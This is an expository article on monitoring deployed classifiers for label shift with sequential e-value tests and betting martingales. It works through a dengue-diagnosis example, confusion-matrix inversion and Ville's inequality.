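# Detecting label shift without labels: sequential e-value tests for deployed classifiers

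## What is label shift, and what is an e-value?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of skin lesions into "malignant" and "benign". Developers train it on examples whose classes they know, and users then run it on new inputs whose classes are mostly unknown. Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes among the new inputs, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, so a large e-value is evidence of a change. Whoever runs the classifier can multiply e-values together as inputs arrive and check the running product after each one, while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a limit chosen at the start.

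### A dengue classifier in an outbreak

Evans and G'Sell's *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2021) studies a classifier for dengue, a mosquito-borne viral infection that doctors easily confuse with other fevers. The data come from *Sensitivity and Specificity of a Novel Classifier for the Early Diagnosis* (2015), for which Nguyen, Ho and colleagues enrolled 5,729 children in southern Vietnam within 72 hours of developing a fever. Laboratory tests confirmed dengue in 1,692 of the 5,707 children analyzed (29.6%). Evans and G'Sell take 30% as the usual prevalence of dengue among patients a clinic would test.

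The classifier receives eight measurements for each patient: vomiting, skin bleeding, body mass index, age, temperature, white blood cell count, platelet count and haematocrit (the share of the blood's volume that red cells occupy). These are the patient's features, denoted X. The true label Y is 1 if the patient has dengue and 0 if not. The classifier outputs a score s(x), its estimate of the probability that a patient with features x has dengue. A clinic that wants a yes or a no compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.33, the classifier flags 70% of the patients who have dengue (its sensitivity) and clears 82% of those who do not (its specificity).

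Then comes an outbreak. Hanoi saw roughly a five-fold rise in dengue in 2009 and again in 2015, and Evans and G'Sell use a rise of that size. Of ten patients tested in ordinary times, three have dengue and seven have something else. Five times as much dengue turns the three into fifteen, next to the same seven others, and 15 out of 22 is 68%. So the proportion goes from π_old = 0.30 to π_new = 0.68. (The outbreak is a simulation: they trained the classifier on 1,000 patients and resampled the remaining 4,720 at the new proportions. A detector that used only the scores picked up the change within a few dozen patients on average.)

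A clinic can't simply count dengue cases as they arrive, because a certain diagnosis can take days. Nguyen and colleagues tested the blood sample from the day of enrolment, first for the virus's genetic material and then for one of its proteins. A child who was negative on both could still have dengue, so they needed a second sample, taken six or more days into the illness, to see whether antibodies had appeared. They drew one from every child who went into hospital, but from only a random 10% of the children who stayed outpatients. For the other outpatients who had tested negative, the label remained "presumptive". This was a research study, and an ordinary clinic may have no access to the gold-standard tests at all. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) use a model for skin lesions to make the general point that nobody would need to predict the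 labels if they were available.

The clinic does have a stream of features and scores, plus the labelled records from before the outbreak. Those records are the null data, meaning labelled data from before deployment, or from before any change, that serve as a baseline for no change.

### Three ways for the data to shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

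P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(Y) is the distribution of the classes, and P(X|Y), the class-conditional distribution, is the distribution of the features among inputs whose true class is Y. P(X) is the distribution of the features over all inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the features.

Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), as in the outbreak. In the Vietnamese data, the median white cell count was 4.74 thousand per cubic millimetre among children with dengue and 8.90 thousand among the others. An outbreak sends the clinic more children with dengue, but there is no obvious reason for it to change the counts within either group, so the old labelled records can still describe the new patients in each group.

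Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Cobb and Van Looveren imagine photographing lesions on patients whose ages vary with the time of day. If the model takes both the image and the patient's age as input, and similar-looking lesions on patients of the same age are malignant as often in the morning as in the evening, then only the mix of inputs changes. A model trained on patients of all ages still works well under this shift.

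Concept shift changes P(Y|X), the relation between features and label. Cobb and Van Looveren apply the term to any shift that affects this relation, while Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, also require P(X) to stay fixed. This stricter kind of shift would occur if the laboratory stopped accepting newly appeared antibodies as proof of dengue. The same children would arrive with the same measurements, but fewer of them would have the dengue label. No amount of unlabelled data could reveal this change, because the distribution of the features would stay the same.

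Under label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays fixed. P(Y|X) changes too. For example, during an outbreak, a low white cell count points to dengue more strongly than it did before. P(X) also changes, which makes it possible to detect the shift from the features. Tenzer and colleagues argue that if P(X|Y) is fixed, any change in the distribution of the features must come from a change in the class proportions.

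### Why repeated looks spoil a p-value

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding from data whether to reject a null hypothesis, here "the prevalence among tested patients is still 30%". Its false-alarm probability, or type-I error, is the chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. A test has level α if that chance is at most α, and α is usually 0.05. The standard tool for building such a test is the p-value, a number computed from the data that has probability at most α of being α or less if the null hypothesis is true. A clinic that waits for 500 patients, computes one p-value and raises the alarm if it is 0.05 or less will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

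This holds for one look, at a sample size the clinic chose beforehand. A monitor looks after every patient, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. If twenty looks each used fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. Successive looks at a growing dataset share most of their data, so the total rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. Chance fluctuations in a running average shrink as data accumulate, but the p-value measures them relative to the standard error, which also shrinks, so eventually a fluctuation is large enough to push the p-value below the threshold. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that, typically, an analyst who keeps collecting data until the p-value drops to α will reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1. This practice is called "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

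Checking an ordinary test repeatedly can substantially inflate its false-alarm rate even in a finite run. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which concerns online experiments comparing two versions of a product, reports simulations in which continuous monitoring raised an ordinary test's false-alarm rate to more than twice its nominal level by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates 1,000 surveys in which no attribute has any effect, and computes p-values after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false-positive rate over the run was far above 5% with ordinary p-values and below 5% with anytime-valid p-values, which keep their guarantee however often the analyst looks and whenever data collection stops.

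Overlap between looks at the data can also make false alarms rarer than intended. Many shift detectors compare a sliding window of recent inputs with the training data, using a threshold meant for a single test. Cobb and Van Looveren found that such detectors can raise false alarms at rates orders of magnitude below the bound their designers rely on. The detector is then far less sensitive than it could be, and its operators don't know how much evidence of shift an alarm provides.

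### E-values, and the bets behind them

An e-value is a non-negative number E, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. This is a condition on an average, whereas a p-value is defined by a condition on a probability. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are. A test that rejects the null hypothesis when E is at least 1/α will reject a true one with probability at most α, by Markov's inequality. If the outcomes where E is at least 1/α had a total probability above α, they alone would push the average above 1.

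Ramdas and Wang explain the definition as a bet between two players. Forecaster claims that nothing has changed. Skeptic doubts this and pays one dollar for a contract that will return E dollars once the data are in. Forecaster is willing to sell if the expected payout, calculated as if the claim were true, is at most one dollar. This is also the condition for E to be an e-value. A large payout casts doubt on Forecaster's claim.

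Suppose for a moment that the clinic did learn each patient's true diagnosis. Skeptic suspects an outbreak, so the contract on the next patient multiplies the stake by 0.68/0.30, or about 2.27, if the patient has dengue, and by 0.32/0.70, or about 0.46, if not. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome after the change divided by its probability before. If the prevalence is still 30%, the expected multiplier is

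0.30 × (0.68/0.30) + 0.70 × (0.32/0.70) = 0.68 + 0.32 = 1

and the bet is fair. If the prevalence has gone up to 68%, the expected multiplier is about 1.69.

Skeptic starts with wealth 1 and stakes all current wealth on each patient. If seven of the first ten patients have dengue, the wealth becomes 2.27⁷ × 0.46³, or about 29 (with unrounded multipliers), whereas if only three have it, the wealth falls to about 0.05. In the real clinic the diagnoses are missing, so the payoff has to be computed from the features, but it still multiplies the wealth after each patient.

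Skeptic may change the terms from one patient to the next based on earlier patients, provided that each contract is fixed before its outcome is known. Treating a p-value as a bet breaks this rule. According to Ramdas and Wang, the reciprocal of a p-value corresponds to the payout from choosing the best contract on a menu after seeing the result. A p-value of 0.01 is therefore weaker evidence than an e-value of 100.

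The wealth after t patients, S_t, is the product of the first t multipliers. If each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it, then the expected wealth after the next bet is never more than the current wealth. No rule for when to stop betting can improve on that if it uses only what the player has seen so far. "Stop after 200 patients" and "stop when the wealth first doubles" are both such rules. ("Stop when the wealth is at its highest" is not, because it requires knowing the future.) The time at which the player stops under such a rule is called a stopping time, written τ. An e-process is a non-negative running measure of evidence with E[S_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ when the null hypothesis is true. Running products of e-values, like Skeptic's wealth, are the main example.

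An example from Ramdas and Wang shows why this is useful. A scientist receives the results of eight coin tosses, all heads except the third, and wants to know if the coin favours heads. If the person who collected the data had planned on eight tosses, the usual p-value is 0.035. If they had planned to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The scientist can't tell which plan was used, or whether there was one. The likelihood-ratio e-value is the same and valid in both cases, as long as the data include every toss from the beginning. Someone monitoring a classifier is usually in the scientist's position, because monitoring ends when the budget runs out or a new model arrives, and nobody writes such rules down beforehand.

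### Ville's inequality and the threshold of 20

Markov's inequality covers the wealth at one moment. A monitor needs a statement about all moments together, and Ville's inequality, which goes back to 1939, supplies it. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any e-process

P(S_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

For the proof, suppose the player leaves when the wealth first reaches 1/α or after N bets, whichever comes first. This is a legitimate stopping rule, so the expected wealth on leaving is at most 1. The final wealth is at least 1/α in every run that reaches that level and at least zero in the others, so the expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α within N bets. That probability is therefore at most α. Since this is true for every N, it is also true for a game without end. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes the same derivation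 as Markov's inequality applied to the process at its stopping time.

For α = 0.05, the threshold 1/α is 20. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the inequality to monitoring a deployed classifier and emphasizes that the bound holds no matter when or why monitoring stops.

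The true false-alarm rate is usually somewhat below α, for three reasons. First, wealth tends to overshoot the threshold: three dengue patients in a row take Skeptic's wealth from 1 to 11.6, and a fourth takes it to 26.4. Second, runs that have not reached the threshold by the N-th bet still hold some money, which the proof treats as zero. Third, bets that are worse than fair lose a little on average at every step.

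An example in Ramdas and Wang suggests that the freedom to look at any time does not require a great deal of extra data. To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with an error rate of 5% in each direction, the best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that declares the coin biased when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, and gives up when it falls to 0.05, needed about 139 tosses on average when the coin was biased. It wrongly declared a fair coin biased in about 4% of simulated runs. The fixed-sample test can reject at a likelihood ratio of 0.96 because it checks the data only once, while the sequential test needs a ratio of 20 but can stop as soon as the ratio gets there.

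## Why can old labelled data describe new unlabelled data?

The clinic's patients are a mixture of two groups, those with dengue and those without, and the old records contain labelled examples of both. Under label shift, an outbreak changes only the relative sizes of the groups. The clinic can therefore use the old records to calculate how its patients' features should be distributed at any prevalence, and compare that with the distribution among patients arriving now.

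### The same components with new weights

With several classes, numbered by k, the distribution of the features over all inputs is

P(X) = Σ P(Y=k) · P(X|Y=k)

where the sum runs over the classes. Statisticians call this a mixture. The class-conditional distributions are its components and the class proportions are its weights. For the dengue clinic,

P_old(X) = 0.30 · P(X|dengue) + 0.70 · P(X|no dengue)

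P_new(X) = 0.68 · P(X|dengue) + 0.32 · P(X|no dengue)

Only the weights differ between the two lines. The median white cell count among the Vietnamese children with dengue was 4.74 thousand, so about half of them had a count no higher than that. If 10% of the other children did too (an invented figure), then 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 22% of all patients have a count that low in ordinary times, and 0.68 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 37% do during the outbreak. Both sums use the same 50% and 10%, which come from the old records.

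The clinic needs to estimate the components only once. The Vietnamese records cover 1,692 children with dengue and 4,015 without. To imitate a clinic where 68% of patients have dengue, an analyst can keep all 1,692 and draw 796 of the others at random. Alternatively, the analyst can keep everyone and weight each child with dengue by 0.68/0.30, or about 2.27, and each of the others by 0.32/0.70, or about 0.46. These weights are also the multipliers in Skeptic's bet on known diagnoses. Evans and G'Sell point out that either method produces a post-change sample from training data alone, if the new proportion is known. For a different outbreak, the analyst only has to change the weights.

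Old records can't be used to estimate the distribution of inputs for a class that never appears in them, and they give a poor estimate if the class appears only rarely. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, therefore require every class in the new data to occur in the old data. If developers can choose how many examples of each class to label, and know nothing about the proportions to come, the paper recommends labelling equal numbers.

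### Reasoning from features to proportions and back

While the components stay fixed, a change in P(X) can only come from the class proportions, as Tenzer and colleagues argue. The converse, that a change in the proportions always changes P(X), needs a further condition. Suppose two different sets of proportions, π and π′, gave the same P(X). Subtracting one mixture from the other leaves

Σ (π_k − π′_k) · P(X|Y=k) = 0

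The components are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them can equal zero only when every weight is zero. If they are, every difference π_k − π′_k must be zero, so the two sets of proportions are the same. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that linear independence is enough to make the proportions unique. They also show that it is necessary in general, because without it two different sets of proportions can fit the same data.

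With two classes, the condition only requires the two components to differ. Any difference between the features of dengue patients and those of other patients makes a change in prevalence detectable in principle, given enough data.

With three classes, the condition can fail even if no two classes have the same feature distribution. Suppose the features of class C are distributed exactly like an equal mixture of classes A and B. Then the proportions (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for A, B and C give the same P(X) as (0.5, 0.5, 0), so class C could disappear without leaving a trace in the unlabelled data. This change follows a blind direction, which is a way of changing the proportions without changing the distribution of the observed data. A detector misses changes along a blind direction, but blind directions don't cause false alarms, because a false alarm is one raised when the proportions haven't changed.

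### Replacing the features with predicted classes

It is hard to estimate the joint distribution of eight measurements, and much harder to estimate that of an image's pixels. On the dengue data, Evans and G'Sell tried a general-purpose method for estimating the ratio of two feature distributions, but it failed to estimate the ratio consistently.

Lipton and colleagues avoid the problem by using the classifier's predictions instead of the features. They imagine a chest X-ray model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The model hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have. But 5% is probably not the true rate, because the model makes mistakes.

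The way to the true rate starts from the fact that a prediction depends only on the features. If the features of each class look as they did before, then so do the predictions for each class, and P(predicted class | true class) carries over from the old data to the new. According to Garg and colleagues, the same holds for any fixed transformation of the features, even one with a random element. The share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to class i is then

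P_new(predicted i) = Σ P_old(predicted i | true j) · P_new(Y=j)

where the sum runs over the true classes j. There is one such equation for each predicted class. Together they form the matrix equation m = Cπ. Here m lists the predicted shares, π lists the new class proportions, and C is the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is P(predicted i | true j). Old labelled data provide C, and the predictions on new inputs provide m. If C is invertible, then π = C⁻¹m. To estimate the matrix, Lipton and colleagues use labelled examples that they held back from training.

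The dengue classifier flags 70% of patients with dengue and, since its specificity is 82%, 18% of the others. At prevalence π, the predicted-positive share is

share = 0.70π + 0.18(1 − π) = 0.18 + 0.52π

This gives 33.6% at π = 0.30 and 53.4% at π = 0.68. In ordinary times the classifier flags slightly too many patients overall, and in the outbreak it flags far too few. The clinic can correct both figures by solving for π:

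π = (share − 0.18) / 0.52

We can recover the prevalence of 68% from a share of 53.4%. This works even with a biased classifier like this one, as long as its error rates within each class haven't changed.

The binary formula predates its use in machine learning. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and Lipton and colleagues report learning after submission that a version had appeared in 1966. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it in general form as (share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *From case counts to probability sampling* applies it to weekly test results in simulated epidemics and describes the estimator as asymptotically unbiased when the test's characteristics are constant. That condition is the label-shift assumption applied to the test's results.

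### What imperfect predictions cost

Prevalence rises by 38 percentage points, but the predicted-positive share rises by only about 20, because it changes by 0.52 points for each point of prevalence. Estimating prevalence from the share therefore requires dividing by 0.52, which also magnifies the random error in the share. With 100 outbreak patients, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 9.6 percentage points, against 4.7 if the clinic knew every diagnosis. Without the diagnoses, the clinic would need more than four times as many patients to get the same precision.

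These figures treat the sensitivity and specificity as known. When they are estimated, their errors add to the total error. Edwards and colleagues analyse a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV in a separate validation study.

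The dengue classifier flags 18% of patients when none have dengue and 70% when all do, so no prevalence can produce an expected share outside that range. If the clinic observed a share of 10%, the formula would return a negative prevalence. In a small sample this could be chance, but in a large one it would mean that the old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply. If the share is between 18% and 70%, the clinic can't detect this problem from the share alone, because some prevalence fits it exactly.

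Detecting a shift does not require inverting the matrix. Lipton and colleagues prove that, when the matrix is invertible and label shift holds, the class proportions have changed if and only if the predicted shares have. They tested this on images of handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from the training and validation data and comparing the classifier's outputs on the validation and test sets. When they removed nothing, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be. When they removed half the fives, comparing outputs detected the shift more often than a leading test on the images themselves, and came close to an idealized test that used the true labels. These results show that predictions retain much of the relevant information, but they come from single tests on fixed batches, so the problem of repeated looks remains.

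### Classifiers with blind spots

The inversion fails if the classifier is as likely to flag a patient without dengue as one with it. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then zero, and the predicted-positive share is the same at every prevalence. Edwards and colleagues note that the formula still recovers the prevalence if the classifier is worse than chance, meaning that a positive result makes disease less likely.

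With more classes, a classifier can be informative about some changes and blind to others. Here is an invented classifier that recognizes class A fairly well but can't tell B from C:

| | True class A | True class B | True class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted B | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Predicted C | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose the true proportions of A, B and C change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). B and C together still make up half of the inputs, and the classifier treats them identically, so the predicted shares stay at 50%, 25% and 25%. More data would not reveal the change. If A instead fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the share of inputs assigned to A would drop from 50% to 38%, which a detector could pick up.

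The remedy depends on where the information was lost. If B and C have the same features, no method that uses only those features can separate them. If their features differ but the classifier's decisions don't reflect the difference, its scores still may. For example, the classifier may never choose a rare class, yet give members of that class somewhat higher scores for it than it gives other inputs. For such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest a soft confusion matrix, which averages the scores instead of counting the decisions. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses. Merging B and C would leave a two-class problem in which the proportion of A can be recovered exactly.

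Lipton and colleagues measure how close a classifier is to being blind to some label shift by the smallest singular value of its confusion matrix in joint form, with entries P(predicted i and true j). This value is zero when some change in the label proportions would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. Their bound on the squared estimation error is inversely proportional to the square of this value, so halving the value quadruples the bound. Developers can compute the value from old labelled data alone before deployment and choose the classifier for which it is largest.

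Matrix inversion discards information, even when the matrix is invertible, because it reduces each score to a class. A patient with a score of 0.34 and one with a score of 0.95 both count as positive at the threshold of 0.33. Garg and colleagues compared matrix inversion with a maximum-likelihood method, which looks for the class proportions that make the observed scores most probable. The maximum-likelihood method had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. Unlike matrix inversion, it requires calibrated scores, meaning that 70% of inputs with a score of 0.7, for example, belong to the class. An e-value can also use the full scores.

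### When the assumption is plausible

Everything so far depends on P(X|Y) staying fixed, and the best reason to expect this is a causal one. If the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, the disease can become more or less common without changing what it does to a patient. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this principle the independence of cause and mechanism. A classifier that infers a disease from its symptoms works in the anticausal direction, from effect to cause.

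The causal direction between features and label isn't always obvious from the task. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a lesion would not change a laboratory diagnosis of melanoma from a biopsy, so the disease counts as a cause of the lesion's appearance. But if a doctor labels a lesion "suspicious" by looking at it, editing the image could change the label. The features then produce the label, and covariate shift is the more natural assumption. The same photographs can therefore suit either label shift or covariate shift, depending on where their labels came from. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

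Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the features and the class, although label shift may still be a good approximation. The dengue classifier isn't a pure case of a disease causing symptoms either, since two of its eight inputs, age and body mass index, are not symptoms. If an outbreak raised the odds of dengue equally at every age, the ages of the children with dengue would be distributed as before. If it raised the odds more for older children, that distribution would change, and so would P(X|Y).

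*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a weaker assumption that could allow for this. The probability of each class can shift differently for different values of some features, such as age. The remaining features only have to keep the same distribution among inputs that share both the class and those values. For example, dengue could rise more among older children, as long as children of the same age with dengue had the same mix of symptoms as before.

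Comparing different sites is riskier than comparing successive months at a single clinic. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 masses in the test data from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, iCAD's were older, and Emory had a higher proportion of Black patients than the training data, so it would be hard to argue that only the mixture weights differed between the datasets.

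The causal story is a reason to expect label shift, but label shift can also occur without it. Tenzer and colleagues tested whether private health insurance became more common in California between 2017 and 2019, using features such as sex, income and whether a person was born in the country. Insurance does not cause any of these, yet they report that the features had the same distribution within each class in both years. They could check this because they had labels from both years, whereas the dengue clinic has no labels for its new patients.

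Another of their experiments compares two language models' accuracy on mathematics questions. The class is whether an answer is correct, and the feature is the verdict of a third model acting as judge. This fits label shift only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. If it wrongly accepted more of the second model's mistakes, the second model would appear better than it is.

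## How is an e-value for class proportions computed from features alone?

Skeptic's first bet on an outbreak used the patients' diagnoses. A bet on their features alone can also be a likelihood ratio, the probability of a patient's features at the new prevalence divided by their probability at the old one. The classifier's score contains all the information about the features needed to compute this ratio, so Skeptic doesn't have to know the joint distribution of the eight measurements.

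### The feature densities cancel

For a patient with features x, the likelihood ratio of the new mixture to the old one is

e(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x) = [π_new · P(x|dengue) + (1 − π_new) · P(x|no dengue)] / P_old(x)

Suppose that the score s(x) is exactly the probability, at the old prevalence, that this patient has dengue. By Bayes' rule,

s(x) = π_old · P(x|dengue) / P_old(x)

so P(x|dengue) / P_old(x) equals s(x)/π_old. In the same way, P(x|no dengue) / P_old(x) equals (1 − s(x))/(1 − π_old). Substituting both into the first line gives

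e(x) = (π_new/π_old) · s(x) + ((1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)) · (1 − s(x))

The formula contains no densities, so the clinic needs only the score, the old prevalence and a suspected new prevalence to compute the e-value. Evans and G'Sell derive this formula and base their dengue detector on it.

For a suspected rise from 30% to 68%, the formula is a weighted average of the multipliers for known diagnoses, 2.27 for dengue and 0.46 for no dengue, with the score as the weight on 2.27. A score of 0.95 multiplies the wealth by 2.18, and a score of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.55. A score of 0.30 leaves the wealth unchanged, because features that produce that score are equally probable at every prevalence.

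The score is the probability of dengue given the features, so its average over all patients at the old prevalence is π_old. The expected value of e(x) before any change is therefore

(π_new/π_old) · π_old + ((1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)) · (1 − π_old) = π_new + (1 − π_new) = 1

e(x) is an e-value for any π_new, however inaccurate. A bad guess about the outbreak can delay detection, but it can't raise the false-alarm probability above α.

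Wealth grows by multiplication, so we compare e-values by their expected logarithm. If the guess is right, no other e-value computed from x has a higher expected logarithm after the change than e(x). To see why, let E be any other e-value computed from x. Dividing by e(x) = P_new/P_old undoes the change of distribution, so the expected value of E/e(x) after the change equals the expected value of E before it, which is at most 1. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected value of log E − log e(x) after the change is at most 0. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) extends this result from a single null distribution to null hypotheses that contain many distributions.

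With K classes, the classifier gives each input a score s_k(x) for every class k, and the same derivation leads to

e(x) = Σ (π_new,k / π_old,k) · s_k(x)

Before the change, the average of s_k(x) is π_old,k, so the expected value of the multiplier is the sum of the new proportions, which is 1. If the proportions of three classes change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the ratios of new to old are 0.6, 1 and 2. An input with scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) then multiplies the wealth by 0.12 + 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.42. Every class must have a positive old proportion, or its ratio is undefined.

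*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) uses the same weighted sum, e(x), as a normalizing constant to test a proposed change with labelled outcomes. Its e-value is the ratio of new to old probability for the observed label, divided by e(x), the average ratio the model expects for that input. Multiplying this e-value by e(x) gives the likelihood ratio for the label and features together, so e(x) is the factor of the evidence that comes from the features alone.

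### Choosing a prevalence means choosing a stake

Collecting the terms that contain the score turns the two-class formula into

e(x) = 1 + η · (s(x) − π_old), where η = (π_new − π_old) / (π_old · (1 − π_old))

This is a bet on whether the next score will be above or below its old average. If η is positive, Skeptic gains when the score is above π_old and loses when it is below. The size of η sets the amount at stake. For the outbreak, η = 0.38/0.21 = 1.81. Other suspicions give other stakes:

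| Suspected prevalence | η | Multiplier for a score of 0.05 | Multiplier for a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.43 | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| 10% | −0.95 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 68% | 1.81 | 0.55 | 2.18 |
| 100% | 3.33 | 0.17 | 3.17 |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, study bets of this form for any quantity X between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of X is m, they multiply factors 1 + λ(X − m), where λ is between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that no single observation can reduce the wealth to zero. If X is the score and m is π_old, then λ is η, and its limits are the values of η for suspected prevalences of 0% and 100%. Every allowed bet therefore corresponds to exactly one suspected prevalence.

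They want a range of plausible values for an unknown mean, so they play one betting game for every candidate m and keep the candidates against which the bettor's wealth has not grown large. The clinic has only one mean to test, so it needs much less computation.

They also prove that the running product is a fair game for every allowed sequence of bets if and only if each observation has mean m given the observations before it. So the false-alarm guarantee only requires that, before the change, the scores average π_old given everything seen so far. This is much weaker than what the derivation assumed, because the scores don't have to be correct for each patient. If their average is higher than π_old, a bet on a rise increases the running product on average even when nothing has changed, and even if the classifier ranks patients perfectly.

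*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this game. Before each observation, the bettor chooses a "witness function" that should take larger values after the change. The payoff depends on the function's value for the new observation minus its average before the change. Zhou and colleagues monitor text and images, where nobody knows in advance what will change, so their bettors keep revising the function using past data. On three real datasets, these adaptive monitors raised the alarm sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

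Under label shift with two classes, the likelihood ratio is a linear function of the score, whatever the new prevalence. Skeptic therefore doesn't need to search for a witness function and only has to choose the sign and size of the bet. With more classes, Skeptic also has to decide which classes to expect more of.

### Betting on predicted classes

Some classifiers output only a class. The e-value is then the probability of the prediction after the change, divided by its probability before. The dengue classifier flags 33.6% of patients at the old prevalence and 53.4% at the new one, so

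- a predicted positive multiplies the wealth by 0.534/0.336 = 1.59
- a predicted negative multiplies it by 0.466/0.664 = 0.70

The expected multiplier before the change is 0.336 × (0.534/0.336) + 0.664 × (0.466/0.664) = 1.

The score formula gives the same multipliers. At the old prevalence, 62.5% of flagged patients (0.21 out of 0.336) and 13.6% of cleared patients (0.09 out of 0.664) have dengue. Entering 0.625 and 0.136 as scores gives 1.59 and 0.70 again, so a hard prediction acts as a score with only two values.

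The table below follows ten patients in an outbreak. The scores are invented, and the classifier flags every patient who scores 0.33 or higher. Both wealths start at 1.

| Patient | Score | Prediction | Wealth from predictions | Wealth from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | positive | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.12 | negative | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.55 | positive | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.81 | positive | 2.81 | 3.31 |
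| 5 | 0.28 | negative | 1.98 | 3.19 |
| 6 | 0.09 | negative | 1.39 | 1.98 |
| 7 | 0.40 | positive | 2.20 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 0.66 | positive | 3.50 | 3.86 |
| 9 | 0.21 | negative | 2.46 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 0.90 | positive | 3.91 | 6.74 |

The wealth computed from predictions reaches 3.9 after six positives and four negatives, in any order. This is some evidence of an outbreak, but far short of the 20 needed for an alarm at α = 0.05. Ten more patients with the same split would bring the wealth to 15, and one more positive after that would bring it to 24.

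Patient 5 narrowly missed the threshold, so using the prediction reduced Skeptic's wealth by 30%, while using the score reduced it by less than 4%. Patients 7 and 10 both count as positive, but their score-based multipliers are 1.18 and 2.09. Predictions can still yield more wealth than scores in a single run. But on average over many patients, the logarithm of the wealth grows at least as fast with scores, provided that the scores are the true old probabilities and the suspected prevalence is right.

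### A predicted class is not a score of 0 or 1

The score formula accepts any number from 0 to 1, so it is easy to enter a predicted class, which is usually stored as a 1 or a 0. Each predicted positive then multiplies the wealth by 2.27 and each predicted negative by 0.46, as if every prediction were a laboratory diagnosis. The ten patients above would give a wealth of 5.9 instead of 3.9.

But the result isn't an e-value. The formula subtracts π_old = 0.30, and the classifier flags 33.6% of patients when nothing has changed. The expected multiplier is

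1 + 1.81 × (0.336 − 0.30) = 1.065

An excess of 6.5% per patient compounds, so after 50 patients with no outbreak, the expected wealth is about 23. Most runs still lose wealth, and a few lucky ones account for the high average, so the false-alarm rate rises less than one might expect from that average. Raising the wealth to the power 0.79 brings the expected multiplier back to just below 1. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the original wealth ever reaches 20 to about 9%, rather than the 5% the clinic assumed.

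The direction of the error depends on the classifier and on the bet. This classifier flags too many patients at the old prevalence, so a bet on a fall to 10% would have an expected multiplier of 0.97. That test keeps its guarantee, but its e-value shrinks on average when the prevalence hasn't changed. If a classifier flags too few patients, the e-value shrinks in this way for a bet on a rise, and a bet on a fall breaks the guarantee.

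Evans and G'Sell use binary predictions in the score formula in some of their comparisons. Those comparisons are still valid because they tune each detector's threshold to the same average time to a false alarm and don't rely on the expected multiplier being 1. They recommend binary predictions only when the features separate the classes. In that case almost every prediction is correct, and 0 and 1 are close to the true probabilities.

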